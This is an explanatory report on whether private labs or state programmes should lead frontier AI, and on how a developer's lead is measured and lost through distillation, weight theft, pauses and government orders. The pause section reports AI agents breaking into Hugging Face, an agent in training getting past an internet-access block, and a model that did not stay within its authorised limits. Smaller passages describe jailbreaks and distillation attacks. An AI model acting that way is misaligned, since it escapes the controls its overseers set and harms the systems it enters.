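# Private labs or state programmes: who should lead frontier AI development, and who gains when a leader falls behind

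## What is being compared and who builds frontier AI now

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies, known as frontier labs, build nearly all of them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in China. Several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. A government could take over some or all of this development by setting up a state programme, in which it owns or directs the training of AI models and decides who may use them. Whether it should is partly an economic question, but many people who raise it are worried about safety and want to know which arrangement makes a catastrophe less likely.

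The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts how the question became urgent in 2026. Anthropic judged its model Mythos too dangerous for general release, and the US government then temporarily restricted access to a public version, Fable 5, although no law settled who had the final say. On 30 November, according to an Axios report reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested letting the government block training and releases, and OpenAI's founders asked for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become.

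### From training run to product

A frontier model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called model weights, that start out random. In the first phase of training, pre-training, the developer has the network repeatedly predict the next word fragment in an enormous quantity of text. An algorithm measures the error in the predictions, works out whether a slightly larger or smaller value of each weight would have reduced it, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. Grammar, facts, programming and reasoning all help with prediction, so the network learns some of each. In the second phase, fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and rewards attempts that succeed, such as code that passes its tests. Most of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests also happens in this phase.

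All this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, running for months in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. The product is a file. If the model has a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, the file takes up two terabytes, about the capacity of a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and can also retrain it quite cheaply to stop refusing requests.

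A developer's most important decision after training is what to do with the weights. Most labs keep them and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse and close accounts. A lab can also restrict who gets access. Anthropic limited access to Mythos to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, because the model was skilled at finding security flaws. Or the developer can release the weights, in which case anyone can download and run the model and nobody can recall it afterwards.

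Rivals can copy part of a model's ability even if its developer keeps the weights private. A rival can buy the model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. This is why two numbers describe how far ahead a developer is. The lead is the time the nearest follower needs to match what the leader can do now, and the effective lead is what remains of that time after allowing for the chance that the follower copies or steals the leader's work.

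### Who pays

In 2025 private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to 1, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The ratio overstates the gap. Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in companies, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, as Stanford HAI notes. Spread evenly, that is a little under $8 billion a year, and adding it to the private Chinese money would still leave the United States ahead by about 14 to 1. (The funds can hardly have spread it evenly, so take this as a rough correction.)

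Capital spending, the money that companies put into buildings, chips and power supply, gives a more recent picture. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 total for the four biggest American spenders at $720–740 billion, based on their October forecasts: Amazon $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total includes some spending outside AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres and plans to spend $88.1 billion for the year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report.

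Chinese spending is harder to estimate. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts it at 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) for 2026, or 15–20% of the American level. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which counts only ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, estimates about $100 billion, according to *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. UDN's *中美科技巨頭AI投資風格大不同 陸企主要投向硬體* cites a lower Bloomberg estimate of about $66 billion for the leading internet companies. Bloomberg's figure now looks too low. Alibaba and Tencent together spent about 132 billion yuan in the third quarter, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*, and at that pace those two companies alone would exceed Bloomberg's total, though Tencent's quarter included large prepayments for computing power.

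Even the highest Chinese figure probably overstates China's position, because a dollar spent there tends to buy less computing. Goldman Sachs estimated, in the first of those two UDN reports, that Chinese-made chips require two to four times as much capital spending as imported ones for the same computing power, and domestic chips should make up more than half of China's 2026 shipments. Chinese companies are also short of money. In Rhodium's sample of 13 listed firms, revenue from the companies' AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's spending, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). "We simply can't afford to train the largest models," DeepSeek's founder said, as quoted in Stan's *China's AI financing gap* (2026). Chinese companies still produce good models. They released 30 notable ones in 2025, against 50 from the United States, according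 to the Stanford count that Quartz reports.

American private funding is also limited. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year. Private leadership in AI depends on investors who expect large profits later. If they lose patience, governments may be asked to pay for frontier AI, whether or not they wanted to run it.

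Governments have so far paid for very little of frontier AI development. The US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, by Stanford HAI's count, roughly a tenth of what Google alone plans to spend in 2026. European governments committed about $3.7 billion over the same years.

### What governments train

The largest American state programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025 with an order published as the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He told the Energy Department to build a platform of supercomputers, laboratories and federal datasets, to train "scientific foundation models" and domain-specific models on it, and to create AI agents that test hypotheses. He did not ask for a general-purpose model to rival those of the frontier labs, so his comparison of the effort to the Manhattan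 Project in the order is misleading about what the programme makes.

The budget would not cover one either. After a year, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and industry another $2.5 billion in resources such as computing and model access, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three of the department's offices, an amount the four American companies above spend in under six hours.

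Genesis also relies on private AI companies. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia are among the firms supplying it with tools and computing credits. *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which the Department of Energy opened in August 2026. The department is developing the initiative's first model, an open-weight model for scientific research called Genesis-Science-1, with a private company, Arcee, according to Bennet (2026) in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*.

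Other governments have gone further towards training their own general models, at smaller scale. In 2025 two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight language model with publicly documented training data and code. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, has published the Falcon series since 2023. Neither Apertus nor Falcon matched the best private models of its day. Elsewhere, governments mostly fund infrastructure and companies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists the European Union's "AI factories", Gulf sovereign wealth capital and India's public computing for domestic developers.

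A government might have a secret frontier model, but chips and electricity on the scale required are hard to hide. Reports from June 2026 provide weak further evidence against a secret US model. They suggested that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which it would have had less reason to do if it had a better model of its own.

China fits neither label well. Its leading developers are mostly private companies that compete for customers and engineers, and The Cairo Review argues that "state steering" describes their position better than nationalisation. Officials can require a company to register its models, subject it to a security review, decide whether it gets state computing power, or make their wishes known. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that ByteDance moved more of its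 2026 budget to domestic chips, partly to heed Beijing's call. Officials who can get this much without owning a lab have little to gain from seizing one, and they would risk driving away the researchers who make it valuable. This is an analyst's reading of Chinese policy, and a crisis could change the calculation. Because officials have this influence, a Chinese company's private ownership is weak evidence of its independence.

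### Private or state as a matter of degree

Five arrangements mark out the range.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who decides on training and release | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated company | The company | The company | A lab bound only by general law and its own promises |
| Regulated company | The company | The company, within rules that a public body enforces | Amodei's proposal for mandatory audits and a power to block releases |
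| State contractor | The company, sometimes with a copy in secure government facilities | Company and government, by bargaining | Claude, Anthropic's model, in classified US systems |
| Part-public ownership | The company | Depends on the votes and vetoes that come with the state's shares | The small stake India's government may take in the developer Sarvam AI |
| Single state project | The government | The government | None at the frontier |

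A company can fit in several rows at once. Anthropic sells to the public, works for the US government (though it fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 over how the military may use its models), and takes part in voluntary government testing. The Cairo Review predicts that Washington will increase its control in stages: first reporting and testing, then conditions on training runs and releases, then classified development and priority access to chips, with a formal takeover only if those fail or a crisis comes. This is called soft nationalisation, meaning state control that grows through contracts, rules and security demands, without full ownership. Centralisation goes furthest, merging a country's or an alliance's frontier AI development into one project.

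Ownership is a poor guide to control. The US government owned no part of Anthropic when it brought about restrictions on access to Fable 5. A state could hold 5% of OpenAI in non-voting shares and have no say over its models. The company has reportedly discussed a stake of that size. The holder of a golden share may own almost none of a company and still have a veto when public safety is at stake. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions this idea among current proposals. Part-ownership can even weaken control because, as Kalash points out, a government that profits from a company may become less willing to investigate it.

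When assessing the safety of any arrangement, it helps to look at its oversight regime, meaning the rules that bind the developer and the bodies that can inspect, stop and punish it. A state project needs oversight as much as a company does, but it may be harder to establish because the inspector and the developer would answer to the same leaders. Most of the choices a government faces lie in the middle rows, though writers still argue for the ends of the range. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for public ownership, while *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues against state control.

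### The dangers on the scale

The comparison covers three kinds of harm. One is accident and loss of control, where a system does serious damage that nobody intended, or acts outside its limits and its developer cannot stop it. In their memo of 30 November, OpenAI's founders warned that this could happen even with a system whose goals are exactly right, if it is too far beyond human understanding. A change of owner does not remove the technical problem, but it might change how much time and care the developer spends on it.

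Another danger is misuse by lone actors, meaning individuals or very small groups without state backing. The relevant measure is uplift, the rise in someone's chance of completing a harmful task from using AI. If a would-be poisoner has a 1% chance of success alone and a 4% chance with a model's help, the uplift is three percentage points, and the total harm depends on how many such people can use the model. This danger grows when developers sell access widely or publish weights.

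The last risk is abuse by whoever controls the system. A company could use its models to manipulate customers or a government that depends on it. A government could use them for surveillance or for ideological control, which Kalash fears could result from badly designed nationalisation. Measures against lone actors can make this risk worse. Moving all frontier models into one guarded site would keep them from nearly all amateurs, but it would also give the people who run the site a capability that nobody outside could match.

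## Measuring how far ahead the leading developer is

A lead is a length of time, but tests of AI models produce scores, so measuring a lead means converting scores into time. The simplest evidence is the gap between two models' scores on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. For a narrow concern such as AI-assisted hacking, the gap on a hacking test may be the best evidence available. A single benchmark is a poor measure of overall progress, because nobody knows how many months a ten-point gap represents, and the number changes as models approach full marks.

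Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this. Each model has one number for its general capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and a steepness, s. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Epoch estimates the test difficulties and its other numbers together from the recorded scores, so it can compare two models that were never given the same test, as long as other models' results link their tests.

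Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 150 and steepness 0.2. Models with ECIs of 150 and 152 should score 50% and 60%, a clear difference. Models with ECIs of 165 and 167 are also two points apart in capability, but they should score 95% and 97%, and a few badly written questions could hide that smaller difference.

The index's scale is arbitrary (Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only differences between models are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon, which the testing organisation METR measures as the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. At that rate, a model eight points behind another has a time horizon about a third as long.

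### Converting points into months

Dividing a gap in ECI points by the number of points the frontier gains in a year, then multiplying by 12, converts the gap into months. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier estimate was about 15 points a year since April 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI score, 167, and the runner-up had 165. That two-point gap was a lead of 1.7 months at the slower pace and 1.6 at the faster one.

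The result is less exact than it looks. Rounding alone could put the true gap anywhere between one and three points, or between under one month and two and a half. Epoch's 90% interval for a recent top model reaches about three points either side of its score. (Errors partly cancel when two models took the same tests, but a two-point lead still only makes it likely that one model is better.)

The pace can also change. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the frontier gained only six points a year, so a two-point gap would have equalled four months. It may now be gaining more than 14 points a year. Globaia, an undated dashboard that uses Epoch's data, lists the best score as 174, seven points above September's record. If the frontier gained those seven points in about three months, a two-point gap now equals less than one month.

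A follower may progress more slowly than the frontier if it is short of chips, or faster if it distils the leader's model. Looking back at how long a follower took to match a particular model avoids guessing its pace. But this can be measured only after the follower has caught up with that model, and by then the leader has usually advanced further.

### One company over another

Which lead matters depends on the decision. A rule that slows a single lab could erode its lead over its nearest rival, while a pause across all American labs could erode the country's lead.

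Companies overtake each other often. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the top spot after GPT-4, up to June 2026, and their median time there was about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and the longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. Epoch counts any rise in the score, however small, as a change of leader, so some leads would be longer if only clear differences counted.

These figures are for individual models, and a company's new model can overtake its old one. Four OpenAI models in a row held the top spot from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026, by Epoch's dates. None of them lasted more than 56 days, but the company led for 180. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then moved ahead by one point, according to ProPakistani, giving the company its first lead since its June 2024 model. Globaia counts 12 changes in the leading company since GPT-4, or one every three to four months.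 Time in first place also doesn't measure how far ahead a company is, since it can lead for half a year without ever being more than a few weeks ahead.

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Zvi, who writes an AI newsletter, reports that the two models tie on the ECI. On the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, however, Fable leads Astra 65 to 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 61.

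OpenAI's recent progress gives a rough idea of how much time those three points represent. The September model, GPT-6 Astra, now scores 57 on Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page. If that score and the 62 come from the same version of the index, OpenAI gained five points in two to three months, and at that pace three points take between one and two months. Two releases are weak evidence for a pace, but the indices differ little once both gaps are converted to months. Anthropic's lead was somewhere between nothing and about two months.

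### The United States over China

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For each day up to late 2025, Epoch measured the gap as the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal.

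The table updates this with Epoch's scores up to 1 September 2026. It shows how long it took a Chinese model to outscore each of several American record-holders, without the one-point allowance.

| American record-holder | Released | First Chinese model to score higher | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 months |
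| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by 1 September | Over 5.9 months |

The time China takes to match American models seems to be getting shorter, but this is partly because recent models have a measured lag only if China matched them quickly. GPT-5.4 Pro had no measured lag yet, though it had already gone almost six months without a Chinese equal.

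The gap also fluctuates. On 15 July the best Chinese model had reached the level that American models had passed seven months earlier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day and cut the gap to four and a half months. By 1 September the gap had grown to six months because no better Chinese model had appeared. GPT-6 Astra then scored almost ten points higher than Kimi K3, which converts to a gap of about eight months. Someone can therefore make the gap look large or small by choosing the date, so an adviser should ask for the average over a year as well as the latest figure.

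Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index gives a much smaller gap, 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026. The figure comes from ratings based on votes by people who compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. As in chess, the difference in points predicts how often the leader wins, so the percentage means little. If the leader has 1,500 points, 2.7% is about 40 points, and a model 40 points ahead should win about 56% of the time. Many voters ask everyday questions that both models answer well, so the votes could be nearly tied even if the leader is half a year ahead on hard tasks, which matter more for safety.

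### Closed models over open ones

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones shows how soon anyone with enough chips can run models as capable as those only a lab's customers can use today. This lag is similar to the gap between Chinese and American models because, as Epoch points out, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The two measures could diverge, since Alibaba now keeps some of its models closed, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus.

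Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models behind closed ones at four months for January to May 2026, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. To get the four-month figure, Epoch recalculated its index many times from resampled test scores and generously counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap of 8 points on the index converts to between six and seven months, so six is the better number for planning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

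Even six months may be too low an estimate of the lead. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. In November, Zvi noted that no open model was yet in Fable's class, and Fable 5 was five months old by then.

### How the measurements go wrong

The largest error comes from models that nobody outside a company can test. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on the ECI, while the best rival model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 155.9. That gap converts to a lead of about five months, but Anthropic passed GPT-5.5 Pro 47 days later with Fable 5. Most likely, Anthropic was never five months behind, because it already had Mythos, a model it kept from the public that had no ECI score.

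Unreleased models can hide a leader's strength as easily as a follower's, and companies' own figures do not show how far apart they are. Anthropic runs its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, but its scores are not comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. A government that wants to know the true lead would have to make every lab run the same tests on its unreleased models and report the results.

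Tests also become less useful for measuring a lead as scores approach the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Another model that scored 100% on ExploitBench could be equal to Astra or far better, and the test could not show which. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test of the same kind, and its predecessor scored 30.3%, so that test can still show differences between models. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra's exposure to old flaws had affected its ExploitBench results, so it built a new version from flaws from the previous three months.

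Corrections to an index can move a model's score by more than the leader's margin. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index on 4 September, fixing errors in answer keys among other things, and listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Five days later it listed the two as level at 53. Astra's score has since risen four points to 57, presumably through further revisions, since the model is the same. The November leaders are only three points apart, so scores from different versions of an index should never be compared.

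A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that passes it the tasks and manages its memory. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. If one developer used the standard harness and a rival used the other, two models equal to GPT-6 Astra would appear about 37 points apart.

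The comparison should also include cost, which the headline score omits. When Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63, so Astra's users could do more than twice as much work for the same money. That difference matters to anyone who plans to run thousands of copies of a model.

A developer can also be far ahead in one skill and ordinary in the rest. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cyber tasks, and gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics but 155 overall. Mistaking the mathematics score for the general one would overstate that developer's lead by more than four months. Judging a specialised skill by the general score may be more dangerous, because a highly specialised model can have a low general score (ECI) and still be very capable in its own field. Epoch's cyber index is the better guide for decisions about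 hacking, and it includes some models that have no general score.

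## How a lead is lost and who gains from it

A lead shrinks when followers speed up, through their own research or by copying. It also shrinks when the leader slows down by choice, on a government's orders, or because a change of control disrupts its work. For safety, it matters who catches up. If Google overtakes Anthropic, the United States is still just as far ahead of China. If a thief publishes Anthropic's weights, Google, the Chinese army and anyone else with enough chips can use the model.

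### A rival's better release

Leaders most often lose first place because a rival finishes a better model. The rival may have had more chips or a better training method, and sometimes it learned the method from the leader. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, calls these methods algorithmic secrets and notes that one may fit into a single sentence. Researchers often carry them in their heads to a new employer or country.

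Google took first place on Artificial Analysis' index in late October with Gemini 4 Carbon, but Zvi pointed out in *AI #192* that nobody outside the company could use it yet. By November Anthropic and OpenAI were both ahead of Google again. Customers gained nothing from Carbon's weeks in first place, though they usually gain from this kind of competition once the better model goes on sale.

For safety, such changes of leader matter mainly if one of the labs is much more careful than the others.

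### Distillation

A company that wants to distil a rival's model writes many tasks in an area where its own model is weak, such as programming. It can train its model on the rival model's answers. It can also use the rival's model to grade its own model's attempts, then reward the attempts with high grades. The company still has to pre-train a model first. Toner says distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, but not steal a whole model.

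Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detailed public figures. Three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore start learning from a new model almost at once, and its lag depends mostly on how fast it can train.

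Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so providers look for patterns across many accounts.

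On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024 (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*). The companies allegedly spread their requests over pools of accounts and sent them through resellers that hid the requests' origin. Some requests were for the reasoning behind an answer the model had already given, because a student model learns more from the steps than from the result alone.

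The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. This is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them, and "likely" weakens it further. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes slightly further than the agencies, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing.

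China rejected the entire accusation. Its embassy in Washington called it a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", and the Foreign Ministry credited Chinese progress to the country's own scientific strength, according to CNN. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

The evidence that Chinese companies distil American models is strong. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers, and the American labs and agencies report similar activity. But all of them want tighter controls on China. The number of requests also shows how hard a company tried, but is weak evidence of how much it gained. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy. Toner, who testified five months earlier from public information, thought it was probably not the main reason that Chinese companies keep up.

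CyberScoop reports that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Fable's answers could have improved the last part of K3's training but can hardly explain most of K3's ability. The other 17 models may have contributed more.

The company that distils a rival's model gains first, saving both time and money. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in April that distilled models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese state can gain too, and Just Security argues for government action because of the risk that copied abilities will reach China's military and intelligence services. Since most leading Chinese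 models are open-weight, their users also benefit, including criminals. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is plausible because a distiller chooses which answers to train on and has little reason to include refusals.

The agencies suggest that labs defend themselves by checking identities more strictly and by giving suspected distillers altered answers or a weaker model without telling them. The Next Web objects that some innocent customers would then get worse answers and never know. A state programme that sold no access would prevent almost all distillation, but the public could not use its models, and the government would have to replace the sales revenue that helps pay for training.

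### Theft of weights

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model without the research team, the months of training or the cost. Much of the debate about preventing such theft goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It defines five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. According to Toner's summary, the study found that labs could make many improvements immediately, but that resisting sophisticated attackers would take large investments over a longer time.

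Two years later, security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below Level 3, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report of 4 December. Defences at that level may stop criminals but could fail against state-backed hackers. Anthropic had admitted this in its August risk report and said that no leading developer had reached the level required.

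Weak defences alone do not prove theft, but Toner lists three well-established cases. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its models. Linwei Ding, a Google employee, copied confidential files in 2022 and 2023, many about the company's AI chips, and was convicted in January 2026. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs.

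Hackers breached Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, twice in October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed the first breach on a criminal group that wanted money. In some cases the attackers reached partly built AI models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. This is the closest of these cases to a theft of frontier weights, but Fireworks is not a frontier lab. Zvi reports that testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack chat the same month through flaws in other companies' software. They meant no harm, but a spy using the same route could have read the kind of research discussion that OpenAI lost in 2023.

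A much more serious allegation is that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American labs. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in late 2026 that this seems "entirely possible", but he gave no evidence, and no public finding supports him so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because a spy agency would probably use a stolen model in secret. China's best public models could stay six months behind while its hackers used a stolen American model.

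The size of the weights file helps defenders somewhat. Copying two terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes about four and a half hours, so an intruder could finish overnight. If the lab let only ten gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights, the theft would take 200 days. A lab with millions of customers would struggle to keep to that limit across all its servers, because the model's answers also have to leave those machines. A state programme with a few thousand users could manage it more easily.

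### Discounting the lead for copying

A leader that might be copied should plan on less than its measured lead. Let L be the measured lead in months, p the chance that a follower copies the leader's work during the period that matters, and r the lead that would remain afterwards. Then

effective lead = (1 − p) × L + p × r

Suppose a lab is six months ahead and has a 40% chance of being copied, which would cut its lead to one month. Its effective lead is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 months. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody outside the intelligence services is well placed to estimate the real chance of copying.

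The four-month lead is an average of two possible cases, one in which the lab is six months ahead and one in which it is one month ahead. If the lab relies on the average and pauses for three months, it has a 40% chance of being overtaken. Someone planning a pause should therefore consider the worse case as well as the average.

Chinese companies have been distilling American models since at least late 2024, so the measured gap of about six months already includes any help this gave them. To avoid counting distillation twice, the discount should cover only theft and any distillation beyond the usual amount.

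The formula can also show whether better security is worth a delay. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official quoted by The Free Press Journal, said that the labs would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can see. These measures could slow development. If they shorten the lead by one month but reduce the chance of copying from 40% to 10%, the effective lead rises from 4 months to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 months. With a one-month delay, the effective lead still grows as long as the chance of copying falls below 25%.

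### A voluntary pause

A leader that pauses alone loses up to a month of its lead for every month it stops. The loss is smaller if the pause covers only some of the work, and it may not show for a while, because models that are nearly finished can still come out on time.

In 2026, OpenAI unintentionally tested how a pause affects a developer's lead. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company stopped part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported on 18 August. It paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, for models being prepared for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. It still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

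A broader pause followed. On 20 September an agent in training got past a block on internet access, and by 25 September OpenAI had announced that it would stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Three days later Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

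Rivals overtook OpenAI that autumn, at least on Artificial Analysis' index, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led at the end of September and Google's Carbon led in October. But the pauses probably explain little of this. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, before OpenAI had announced the broader pause, so it must have done nearly all the training earlier. Anthropic had also paused some of its own riskier training for several weeks, as it disclosed at the end of August.

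OpenAI recovered quickly, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra had put it level with Anthropic or at most about two months behind. OpenAI's customers got a new flagship about a month later than planned. There was no sign that a Chinese company had overtaken it. A lab a few weeks ahead of its nearest rival can lose first place during a short pause, but the US lead over China, at six months or more, leaves much more room for one. One autumn is too little evidence to predict the effects of a six-month pause.

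The public gains from a pause if the developer uses the time to make its next model safer. Rivals gain the same time unless they stop too, and the public loses much of this benefit if a less careful company leads when the pause ends.

### A government order or dispute

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. The Commerce Department issued the order on 12 June under its export control powers, and a US official confirmed it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both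 models for everyone, including Americans.

The reason is less certain. Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) describes a report from Amazon that reached the Trump administration and raised fears in the White House about China's access to the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Neither side has published enough evidence for outsiders to settle the dispute.

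Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement "a fragile truce". *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards that blocked some hacking questions and passed them to an older model, and that some users complained ordinary programming had got worse too.

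For those 18 days, customers who wanted the best general model had to go back to OpenAI, which had led until Fable 5 appeared. OpenAI did not get better at building AI as a result. Anthropic kept its weights and could go on with its research, though without its foreign staff using the two models. OpenAI had its own delay, because the government required a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. A short order of this kind mainly changes who can sell a model. If it lasted a year, it would also reduce the revenue that pays for the next one, and then the lead in ability would suffer too. (The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year had a similar effect on defence sales.)

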